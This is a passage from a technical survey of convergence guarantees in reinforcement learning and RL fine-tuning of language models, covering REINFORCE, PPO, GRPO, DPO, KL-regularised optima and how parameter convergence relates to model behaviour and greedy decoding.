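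An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, also speeds up learning. Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that the error then falls exponentially, but the policy converges to a different limit than it would without the bonus. If two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 and the bonus has weight 0.5, the policy converges to choosing the better action 88% of the time. The KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning also changes the optimum. In *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) describe a general trade-off in which a bonus can remove local optima from the training objective, but a strong bonus can also move the objective's maximum away from the policy with the highest return.

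### REINFORCE with any constant step size

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method for sampled actions. It samples an action from the policy, observes the reward, and raises or lowers the probability of that action in proportion to the reward. SGD with a constant step size normally keeps moving around a minimum without settling, but here the noise fades as the policy becomes more deterministic. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, use this to prove convergence at a rate of 1/t with a sufficiently small constant step size.

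*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit on the step size for bandits in which no two actions have the same average reward. The proof first shows that the policy can't get stuck on one action. Suppose that from some update onwards it chose only action A. By a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, the probabilities of the other actions would then sum to a finite number over the whole run. Each update to A's parameter is proportional to the total probability of the other actions, so that parameter would stay bounded, and so would all the others. But a softmax policy with bounded parameters keeps every action's probability above some fixed positive number, so the policy would almost surely choose another action again, which contradicts the assumption.

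This argument guarantees only that the policy chooses at least two actions infinitely often. *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu et al., NeurIPS 2025) proved that the policy chooses every action infinitely often. It also removed the assumption about ties and extended the result from bandits to finite-horizon Markov decision processes, in which each episode has a limited length. REINFORCE with any constant step size therefore converges to an optimal policy in these problems without an exploration bonus.

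An action that is chosen infinitely often can still be chosen very rarely. If an action has probability 1/n at update n, the policy chooses it about 14 times in the first million updates and only about 7 more times in the next 999 million. The lemma also applies to bad actions. Their probabilities tend to zero, but if training continues forever, the policy never stops choosing them entirely.

With large steps, a policy can take impractically long to sample the better action. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the policy starts at 50% for each. If it samples the worse action first, one update with step size 100 reduces the probability of the better action to about 2 × 10⁻²². The theorem guarantees that the policy will eventually sample the better action, but no real run would last long enough.

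The experiments in *Small steps no more* show a milder form of this. On a problem with four actions, where the earlier theorem would have required a step size below 0.00007, all ten runs converged quickly with step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million updates, one run in ten was still far from optimal with a step size of 100, and three in ten with a step size of 1,000.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves a related result for data generated by an outdated copy of the policy. Reward-weighted training of a softmax policy still converges to the best action for any fixed amount of staleness, if the step size is small enough relative to the highest reward. The theorem assumes infinitely many samples per update, so it does not account for the unlucky draws that delay REINFORCE.

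### The usual discounted update

The theorems above assume that updates follow the gradient of expected reward, at least on average, but many implementations don't do this. For discounted rewards, the true gradient multiplies the contribution of the action at time t by β^t, because its consequences arrive later. Developers usually leave that factor out, although they keep the discount in their estimate of how much reward follows each action. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight popular algorithms and found that all of them omitted the factor, but only one of the papers acknowledged doing so.

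They prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example an agent makes up to two choices. It has to choose action 1 in the first state to reach the second, and choose action 1 again there to earn a reward of 1. Let σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂) be the probabilities of those choices, where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average updates to the two parameters are

F₁ = β · σ′(θ₁) · σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁) · σ′(θ₂).

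If these were the partial derivatives of one function, differentiating F₁ by θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating F₂ by θ₁. The first gives β · σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and the second gives σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), so they differ whenever β is below 1. The update is therefore not the gradient of any function, and a theorem about stochastic gradients doesn't apply to it directly.

An update can improve an objective without being its gradient, and in that example both updates push in the right direction. Nota and Thomas construct another example in which they do not. The agent has a single parameter, so it chooses action 1 with the same probability p in every state. Its first choice gives a reward of +1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. Its second gives −2 for action 1 and +2 for action 2, but action 1 leads to a later reward of +100 and action 2 to −100. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward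 counts towards the discounted objective. Always choosing action 1 therefore maximizes both the discounted and the undiscounted objectives.

The true discounted gradient ignores the second choice and pushes p up at a rate of 2p(1 − p). The usual update counts both choices equally, and since it can't see the later reward, its direction is

2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p).

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so p tends to 0. The total reward tends to −99 and the discounted reward to −1, the worst possible value of each. The parameter tends to minus infinity, so training approaches the worst policy but never reaches a fixed point. The updates are exact, so noise does not cause the failure.

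A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas state that similar examples exist for 0.99 and above if episodes are long enough. Shared parameters are normal in neural networks. However, the reviewed algorithms differ from the simple update in other ways, so the counterexample does not automatically apply to them, and methods that omit the factor have worked well in practice. The problem does not arise if training uses no discount or each episode has only one step.

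### The exploration condition

Q-learning needs infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and the softmax theorems need a starting distribution that covers every state. Mei, Xiao and colleagues give an example in which each state is a separate bandit problem and every action leads back to the same state. If training never starts in one of those states, the gradient for its parameters is zero, and the policy there stays as it was at initialisation.

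Even in a connected environment, an agent may almost never reach a reward. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of states with four actions in each, where only one action moves the agent forward and only the far end gives a reward. If the forward action has a probability below 1/4 in every state and the chain has about 100 states, the gradient is smaller than about 10⁻¹². The policy is far from optimal, but a test for a small gradient would accept it.

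Irreversible actions make the condition impossible to meet in a single continuing run. Suppose a robot can drive off a ledge that it can't climb back up. For Q-learning to estimate the value of driving off, the robot must do it infinitely often, but after the first time it can't return to the top. Exploring only occasionally doesn't help, since a robot that drives off with 1% probability on each visit has less than a 1% chance of still being at the top after 500 visits. The theorem of Liu, Xie and Zhang excludes such environments by assuming that random actions can eventually lead from any state to any other.

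No algorithm can remove this obstacle without further information. For example, a learner might have a single chance to pull one of two levers. In one possible world, the left lever leads to permanent success and the right to permanent failure, and in another the outcomes are reversed. The learner has the same data in both worlds before it pulls, so it chooses the left lever with the same probability in each. It therefore fails with probability at least one half in at least one of the worlds, however long it trains afterwards.

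The finite-horizon theorem for REINFORCE relies on restarting episodes. Developers can do this in a simulator, for example by putting a robot back on a ledge, but applying the result outside the simulator also requires assuming that the simulated ledge resembles the real one.

Finite-time results replace "infinitely often" with a number, which usually depends on how well the training data cover the states that matter. Agarwal and colleagues measure coverage with a mismatch coefficient D, the largest ratio between the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state and the probability of starting training there. For softmax policy gradients with a strong penalty on small probabilities, they prove that the best iterate comes within ε of the optimal value after at most

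320 · S²K²D² / ((1 − β)⁶ε²)

updates, where S is the number of states and K the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, D = 100, β = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is about 5 × 10¹⁷ updates. If training never starts in a state that the optimal policy uses, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

E³ and R-MAX, two algorithms that explore deliberately, solve the chain on which policy gradients fail, and the number of samples they need grows only polynomially with the size of a tabular problem. R-MAX does this by assuming that any action it has not tried enough gives the maximum reward, so it would send the robot over the ledge. The fall need not violate the guarantee, because results of this type usually limit the number of time steps at which the learner does much worse than an optimal policy would from its current state, and at the bottom of the ledge even an optimal policy has little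 left to gain. A developer who wants to prevent the fall needs a separate measure, such as removing the action or giving the learner information about the ledge before it starts.

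## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

After pre-training a language model, developers often fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt x and writes a response y, which earns a reward r(x, y). The reward comes from a reward model trained on human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Most theorems treat the whole response as one action, so the missing discount factor that was a problem in the previous section does not matter here.

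To keep the model close to the policy it started from, the reference policy π_ref, developers often subtract a KL penalty and maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. From here on, β is the weight of this penalty, not a discount factor.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

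where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the only optimal policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to turn a guarantee about the objective into one about the policy. For example, if β = 0.1 and J is within 0.01 of its maximum, the KL divergence from π* is at most 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of responses then differs from its value under π* by at most 22 percentage points. With β = 0.01 and the same shortfall in J, the bound rises to 71 points.

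The optimal policy π* is unique only on the training prompts, because the objective has no term for other prompts. Even on the training prompts, many parameter settings can produce the same policy, since adding a constant to the scores of all responses leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the network can't represent π* exactly, there may also be several equally good approximations.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses:

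| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.0004 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.0096 |
| C | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

At β = 1 the weights are 0.70, 0.29 × e ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20, and dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. At β = 0.25 the exponents are four times as large, and C has almost all of the probability.

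Now suppose that C's high reward is an error of the reward model and that its true reward is 0. The true average reward is 0.29 under the reference policy, 0.47 at β = 1, and less than 0.01 at β = 0.25. Fine-tuning with the same faulty reward model can therefore raise the true average reward or reduce it almost to zero, depending on β. At β = 0.25, a proof of exact convergence certifies that the model will give the wrong response 99% of the time, and a run that stopped early might have produced a better model.

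Exact convergence also guarantees a limit on how much more likely a rare response can become, even if the rewards are wrong. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, no response becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For R = 3, that factor is 20 at β = 1 and about 163,000 at β = 0.25. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is then at least 22,000, so the limit is useful only for the very rarest responses.

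### Guarantees about the gradient

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes several updates from each batch of sampled actions. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the data, so PPO weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward, which PPO uses to calculate each action's advantage. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) shows that clipping removes an action's contribution to the gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio has risen above the range, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio has fallen below the range.

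*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that covers both clipping and the reuse of data. The theorem bounds the smallest expected squared gradient at the start of any pass through a batch, so it applies to the best iterate and not the final model. The policy can be a neural network if the gradient of its log-probabilities is bounded and changes at a bounded rate. The bound includes one term for the sampling noise in each batch and another for the critic's error, and both remain however long training lasts. The analysis leaves out the KL penalty, and Döring and colleagues describe their constants as huge.

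Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) proves that Dr. GRPO's average update points along the true gradient, and that the expected squared gradient, averaged over T updates, falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

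As with the tabular policies in the previous section, a small gradient is weak evidence of success. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a correct response earns 1 and any other response earns 0. If J is now the success rate on one prompt, its gradient is

J(1 − J) · (g⁺ − g⁻),

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the average gradients of the log-probability over correct and incorrect responses. The factor J(1 − J) is the same for a success rate of one in a million as for a failure rate of one in a million.

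Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this ambiguity by assuming a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall in expected reward. This lets them bound the final policy's shortfall. With step sizes proportional to 1/n, they also show that the parameters approach the set of maximisers, though not necessarily a single point, and derive the limiting distribution of the shortfall. Their main analysis omits the division by the standard deviation, the reuse of data and the KL penalty, but a supplement extends the parameter result to all three.

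The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the shortfall, is hard to satisfy. For a softmax choice between one correct and one incorrect answer, with the difference between their scores as the only parameter, the squared gradient divided by the shortfall is J²(1 − J), where J is the probability of the correct answer. This ratio tends to 0 as J approaches 0 or 1, so the condition fails unless the scores stay bounded.

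### Step sizes that are too large

Suk and Duan prove a result about the success rate itself. Let η be the length of an update and Δ the component of g⁺ − g⁻ in the update's direction. They assume that the gradient of a response's log-probability never exceeds G in size and changes by at most L times the distance moved. One update then changes the log-odds of success, ln(J/(1 − J)), by Δη, give or take (L + 8G²)η². If η is at most

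Δ / (2(L + 8G²)),

the error is no more than half the gain, so every update with positive Δ makes progress. Once the values of Δη add up to 10, the log-odds have risen by at least 5. A success rate that started at 10% is then at least 94%, and one that started at 0.1% is at least 13%. This holds for the last iterate on a single prompt.

Longer updates can lower the success rate even if each one points in a favourable direction. Suppose an update multiplies the weight of the correct response by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and the weights of two equally likely wrong responses by e⁻³ and e². The total weight of the wrong responses grows 3.7 times, so the odds of success fall by more than half, even though the average change in log-weight is +0.5 for the correct response and −0.5 for the wrong ones. An update a tenth as long in the same direction would have raised the odds by 7%.

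Suk and Duan construct a problem in which the success rate falls at every update and converges to zero if the step size η is above 60Δ/(L + G²) and below a further limit. The constants are not sharp, and the proof covers only this problem, so a run with steps this large will not necessarily fail.

Suk and Duan also prove a version for responses made of many tokens, in which the safe length of an update is inversely proportional to the typical response length and, near perfect performance, proportional to 1 − J. GRPO divides by the response length, which matches the theory, but its updates shrink only like √(J(1 − J)). Relative to the safe length, its updates are therefore about 10 times longer at a 99% success rate than at 50%, and about 100 times longer at 99.99%. They suggest that this may be why GRPO training sometimes stalls below a perfect score.

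### The base model's chance of success

If a model never produces a correct response, a right-or-wrong reward gives it nothing to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that the number of iterations needed to bring the expected error down to ε is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

1 / (αγ²ε),

where α is the chance that the policy generating the training responses, such as the base model, answers correctly. If α falls from 10% to 0.01%, the bound becomes 1,000 times larger. The theorem assumes that training changes only the last layer of the model and that each prompt has one correct response. It also assumes that some setting of that layer scores each correct token above the alternatives by a margin γ. The guarantee holds in expectation, and in the version with a constant step size it applies to the average of the iterates.

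For long responses, α can be extremely small. A model that picks each of 20 tokens at random from 1,000 options has a 10⁻⁶⁰ chance of writing a particular response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that if training rewards only the complete response, the number of reward queries needed to improve much beyond the base model may grow exponentially with the response length. A reward that checks each token as the model writes it removes this exponential dependence. The exponential result describes worst cases, so it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning could teach a particular model a dangerous skill that its base model lacks.

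A good base model doesn't guarantee fast training, because the chance of an optimal response can fall during training. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt in which the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six, so the best of 25 responses is optimal about 99% of the time. But REINFORCE, even with exact gradients, first makes optimal responses exponentially rare while the expected reward keeps rising. The number of updates needed to get within ε of the highest reward and stay there is exponential in 1/√ε.

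A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't solve this problem. A strong penalty limits the collapse but moves the optimum too far from the highest reward. In the table above, the reward at the optimum for β = 1 is only 0.82 out of a possible 3. A penalty weak enough to allow near-maximal reward also lets the policy drift far enough from the base model for the collapse to happen.

### Resetting the reference policy

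Huang and colleagues' solution is to keep the penalty strong but periodically replace the reference policy with the latest policy. According to them, the published training procedures for DeepSeek's and Kimi's models do this. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the policy after t rounds is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)/β),

where π_ref is still the original reference. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.25, so the model gives response C 99% of the time. With further rounds, this probability tends to 1. Resets therefore change the limit from a compromise between reward and closeness to the base model into pure reward maximisation, even though every round includes a KL penalty.

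Huang and colleagues prove that, for a version of PPO without clipping, the final policy is within ε of the highest possible expected reward with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is useful if the reward is right. The bound on the number of gradient steps grows like 1/ε³ and in proportion to the inverse of the base model's chance of an optimal response, averaged over prompts. For an algorithm close to the one used for Kimi's models, the bound grows like 1/ε^3.5. Both theorems assume a softmax policy over fixed features and a reward that is linear in the same features.

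With clipping, the theorem allows a more general policy class, but it assumes that the class is finite and contains the exact optimum of every round. It also assumes that the optimiser gets close enough to the best policy in each round, so it bounds the number of samples but not the number of gradient steps.

Kim and colleagues regard the same limit as a flaw. They want the model to learn the distribution π*, but with repeated resets it collapses onto the response with the highest reward.

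### How GRPO's normalisation changes the limit

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes what training converges to. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO optimises an arcsine transform of the expected reward, J. With right-or-wrong rewards, J is the success rate on a prompt and the standard deviation is √(J(1 − J)). Dividing the gradient of J by this gives the gradient of 2 arcsin(√J). For one prompt, J and its transform are both highest at J = 1. If a model can't reach 100% on every prompt, however, the transform changes which prompts end up with low success rates. Success rates of 100% and 58% on two prompts score higher under the transform than 80% on both, although their average is lower (79%).

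If outcomes are random, the optimum can move even for a single prompt. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

One experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers. The model was a table that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. GRPO converged to 0.99 wherever the true rate was above one half and to 0.01 wherever it was below. In the other experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, using real data, and tested it on genes it had not seen disabled in training. They measured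 calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

| Algorithm | Artificial data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four algorithms, at 75% on the artificial data and 67% or 68% on the gene data. A developer who checked only whether predictions fell on the right side of 50% would have missed the problem. All four algorithms used clipping in the gene experiment, so clipping was not the cause.

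An example with two possible predictions shows why dividing by the standard deviation has this effect. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model sometimes states 0.7 and sometimes 0.8. If the outcome is "yes", stating 0.8 earns 0.13 more than stating 0.7, and if it is "no", stating 0.8 earns 0.41 less. Stating 0.8 therefore earns less on average, because 0.7 × 0.13 is less than 0.3 × 0.41. But every response in a group is scored against the same outcome, so the group's standard deviation is proportional to the difference in reward between the two predictions. After the division, a "yes" favours 0.8 exactly as much as a "no" counts against it. Since "yes" is more common, GRPO moves towards 0.8, and the same argument favours 0.9 over 0.8. This bias is similar to that of Adam without memory, whose sign-only steps ended at the median instead of the mean in an earlier section.

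### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better, without a separate reward model. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β ln[π(b)/π_ref(b)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The usual Bradley–Terry assumption is that annotators prefer a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)) for some reward r. The average loss is then lowest when the policy's implied preferences match the annotators', and the KL-regularised optimum π* achieves this. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls such a result convergence, but it describes the global minimum of the loss and doesn't show that training reaches it.

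Even at the minimum, a model can predict the right preference and still usually give the worse response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that DPO determines preferences by comparing each response's probability with its probability under the reference policy. In the three-response example with β = 1, C becomes 12 times as likely as under the reference policy and A becomes less likely, so the implied preference for C over A is 95%. The model still gives A about 3.5 times as often as C.

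How fast DPO learns depends on where its preference pairs come from. Kim and colleagues study a version that collects new pairs from the latest policy in every round but keeps the original reference policy. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a softmax policy over fixed features that can represent π* exactly, and enough variation in those features under π* to determine the parameters. They also assume that each round minimises the DPO loss, which is convex for this policy class. If the batches are large enough, then with high probability the distance between the final policy's parameters and those of π* is within a bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a floor set by the batch size. The same bound applies to the KL divergence from π*.

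If all the pairs come from the base model, training converges much more slowly in the worst case. Let C measure how poorly the base model's responses cover what is needed to learn π*, and let R bound the size of the parameters. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, reaching a parameter error of ε takes at least C/ε² pairs from the base model. If new pairs are collected in every round, it takes the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε) pairs. For C = 1,000,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million pairs from the base model, compared with about 5 million when new pairs are collected in every round.

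*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds how far a cautious variant of DPO, trained on fixed data, falls short of the optimal policy on the KL-regularised objective. The bound loosens as the data cover that policy less well. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that its convergence argument still applies to neural networks if the log-probabilities and their gradients change at a bounded rate, but the explicit constants in its bounds require a softmax policy over fixed features.

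These guarantees depend on the annotator just as the earlier ones depend on the reward model. Kim and colleagues assume that the annotator reports the true preferences, and note that if the annotator does not, the learned preferences converge to the annotator's own.

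## Convergence of parameters and convergence of behaviour

A training run produces sequences of losses, parameters and input–output functions. An input–output function maps each input to an output or, in a language model, to a probability for each possible next token. Claims about behaviour are claims about this function, but most of the theorems in earlier sections concern the loss, its gradient or the parameters. The parameters determine the function, and the function determines the loss. Without extra conditions, though, different parameters can give the same function, and different functions can give the same loss.

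### Loss, parameters and function

The loss determines the function if it reaches the lowest value that any function could achieve. With cross-entropy loss, a language model's average loss exceeds that value by the average KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's. If this excess tends to 0, the model's predictions converge to the true ones, on average over the training distribution. If the loss levels off above that value, many different functions can have the same loss. For example, if two prompts are equally common, a model that answers only the first correctly can have the same loss as a model that answers only the second correctly.

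Runs can diverge from one another even while all of them improve. In the Pythia language models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied, the loss kept falling during the phase when the models began to use context and runs with different seeds diverged.

Different parameters can also give the same function. Suppose a model predicts abx from an input x, and the correct answer is always x. Every pair with ab = 1 is correct for every input, including a = b = 1, a = b = −1, and a = 1,000 with b = 0.001. Two training runs can therefore both reach zero error with parameters that are arbitrarily far apart. In large networks, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ equivalent arrangements.

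*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that a network's function depends continuously on its weights, but that nearly identical functions sometimes require very different weights. The paper constructs a sequence of functions that shrinks to zero even though any weights that produce it must grow without limit.

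In practice, behaviour can settle while the weights keep moving. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, tracked Pythia models between updates 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to time, as in a random walk. The corresponding measure for the models' predictions on 10,000 texts grew roughly as time to the power 0.2, so ten times as many updates increased it by a factor of only 1.6. This exponent was higher in the larger models, rising from 0.15 to 0.33, so their predictions had settled less.

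*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) conjectures that modern networks quickly reach an equilibrium distribution over functions, even if their parameters take very long to reach one. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result, that the average of the loss over time can stop changing even if the weights never approach a stationary point, but their theorem doesn't determine how high that average will be.

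### Weights that grow without limit

In logistic regression, the weights can diverge while the behaviour converges. Take a single training example with input 1 and label "yes". A model with one weight w gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). If t is the number of updates times the step size, then for small steps

dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^w and integrating from w = 0 gives

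w + e^w = t + 1.

For large t, the exponential dominates the left side, so w is about ln t and the loss is about 1/t. At t = 1,000 the weight is 6.9 and the loss is 0.001. At t = 1,000,000 the weight has doubled to 13.8 and the loss is 0.000001. The weight never converges, but the probability of "yes" rises only from 99.9% to 99.9999% between these two times.

On other inputs, the model's output can take much longer to converge. The model gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) on an input x, which tends to 1 for every positive x. But for x = 0.01 the probability is only 53% at t = 1,000,000, and it doesn't reach 99% until t is about 10²⁰⁰.

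With several features, the weights form a vector. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, assume that the data are linearly separable, which means that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. They prove that gradient descent without noise, from any starting point and with a small enough constant step size, then gives

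w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t),

where t now counts updates and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The nearest examples determine this direction because an example's gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, so the examples with the lowest scores eventually supply almost all of the gradient. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large constant step sizes. Soudry and colleagues show that Adam can converge to a different direction.

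After t updates, the loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/ln t. Reducing that error tenfold requires raising the number of updates to the tenth power, for example from 1,000 to 10³⁰.

A model's answer to a new input can therefore change long after the training loss looks flat. Suppose the training examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled "yes", and the weights start at (0, 5). Each weight follows its own copy of the one-dimensional equation, and the ratio of the two weights tends to 1. The score of the new input (1.01, −1) is 1.01w₁ − w₂, which starts at −5 and becomes positive only when the number of updates times the step size reaches about 1,950. By then the total training loss is about 0.001, and the model has classified both training examples correctly since the first update.

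Held-out loss can also be misleading. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually grows like ln t, because the growing weights push the predicted probability of the wrong answer towards 1. Soudry and colleagues observed a similar pattern in an image classifier, although their theorem does not cover training all the layers of a deep network. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the share of validation images misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

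### Choosing the most probable token

If the parameters converge, then by the continuous mapping theorem, any continuous function of them also converges. More generally, let X(n) converge to X almost surely, in probability or in distribution, and let g be a function that is continuous except on a set that X falls in with probability 0. Then g(X(n)) converges to g(X) in the same sense. For a fixed prompt, a network's next-token probabilities depend continuously on its parameters, so they converge too.

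Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, breaks this continuity. Suppose a model has one parameter x, the score for refusing a request minus the score for complying, so greedy decoding refuses when x is positive. If x is the running average of coin tosses from the section on shrinking steps, it converges to 0 almost surely but changes sign infinitely often. The probability of refusing converges to 50%, while the greedy response switches between refusing and complying forever.

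The theorem doesn't apply here because the limit is exactly at the jump. In the earlier two-parameter model, where the sign of y determined whether the model refused or complied, the final value of y is random and equals 0 with probability 0, so the greedy response in each run eventually stops changing.

Every actual run stops some distance from its limit, so near ties matter too. If each score is within ε of its limit, the leading score may be too low by ε and the runner-up too high by ε. The greedy token is guaranteed to match the limit's only if the top two scores at the limit differ by more than 2ε.

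Rounding errors provide evidence about how common such near ties are, because they shift a model's scores slightly without any further training. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the next tokens a small Qwen model chose when it processed sequences alone and in batches of 32. Batching changes the order of some additions, and therefore the rounding. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed. The gap was below 0.05 in all 62, but in only 4.3% of choices overall.

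One changed token can alter all the text after it. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats and found that 49% to 100% of greedy responses differed, depending on the model and the task. On a set of mathematics problems, changing the format altered whether one model's final answer was correct for 19% of prompts. Differences in wording can also be harmless. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 greedy responses to one question about Richard Feynman included 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

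Greedy choices are also unstable during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that in deep Q-learning on Atari games, a few updates change the greedy action in a large fraction of states.

Sampling from the probabilities removes the jump. With two tokens, a shift of 0.001 in the gap between their scores changes each probability by at most 0.00025. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies the same problem for changes in the reward. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to the other. An entropy bonus prevents this by making the optimal policy more random.

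### Small differences over long responses

A small difference at each step can become a large one over a whole response. Suppose that at each step a model has a 0.1% chance of deviating from what the limit model would have done, given that it has not deviated so far. The chance of no deviation in 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of at least one is 63%. Reducing this to 1% requires a chance of about 0.001% at each step.

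If we know only that 0.1% of all steps are deviations, the chance that a 1,000-step response contains at least one could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Such responses contain one deviation on average, but the deviations could all fall in one response out of every 1,000, or each response could contain exactly one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors a useful null model for AI agents on long tasks but not an empirically confirmed law, and reports that outcomes tend to be either fine or catastrophically derailed.

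The effect of a deviation depends on whether the model can recover. If each deviation affects only one step, a 0.1% chance per step spoils one step in 1,000 on average. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers a learner that never recovers, whose expected loss over H steps grows like H² until most attempts fail. At the same 0.1% chance, this learner loses an average of about 5 steps out of 100, but 368 out of 1,000. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

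Because errors compound, a guarantee that assumes exact convergence can fail when training only gets close to the minimum. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies policies that learn by copying an expert's actions. Its bound on lost reward doesn't grow with the number of steps H if the expert is deterministic, the candidate policies include the expert's, and training exactly minimises the share of steps on which the policy disagrees with the expert. If training stops ε above the minimum, the lost reward can be at least R·H·ε, where R is the largest possible total reward. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is the entire reward.

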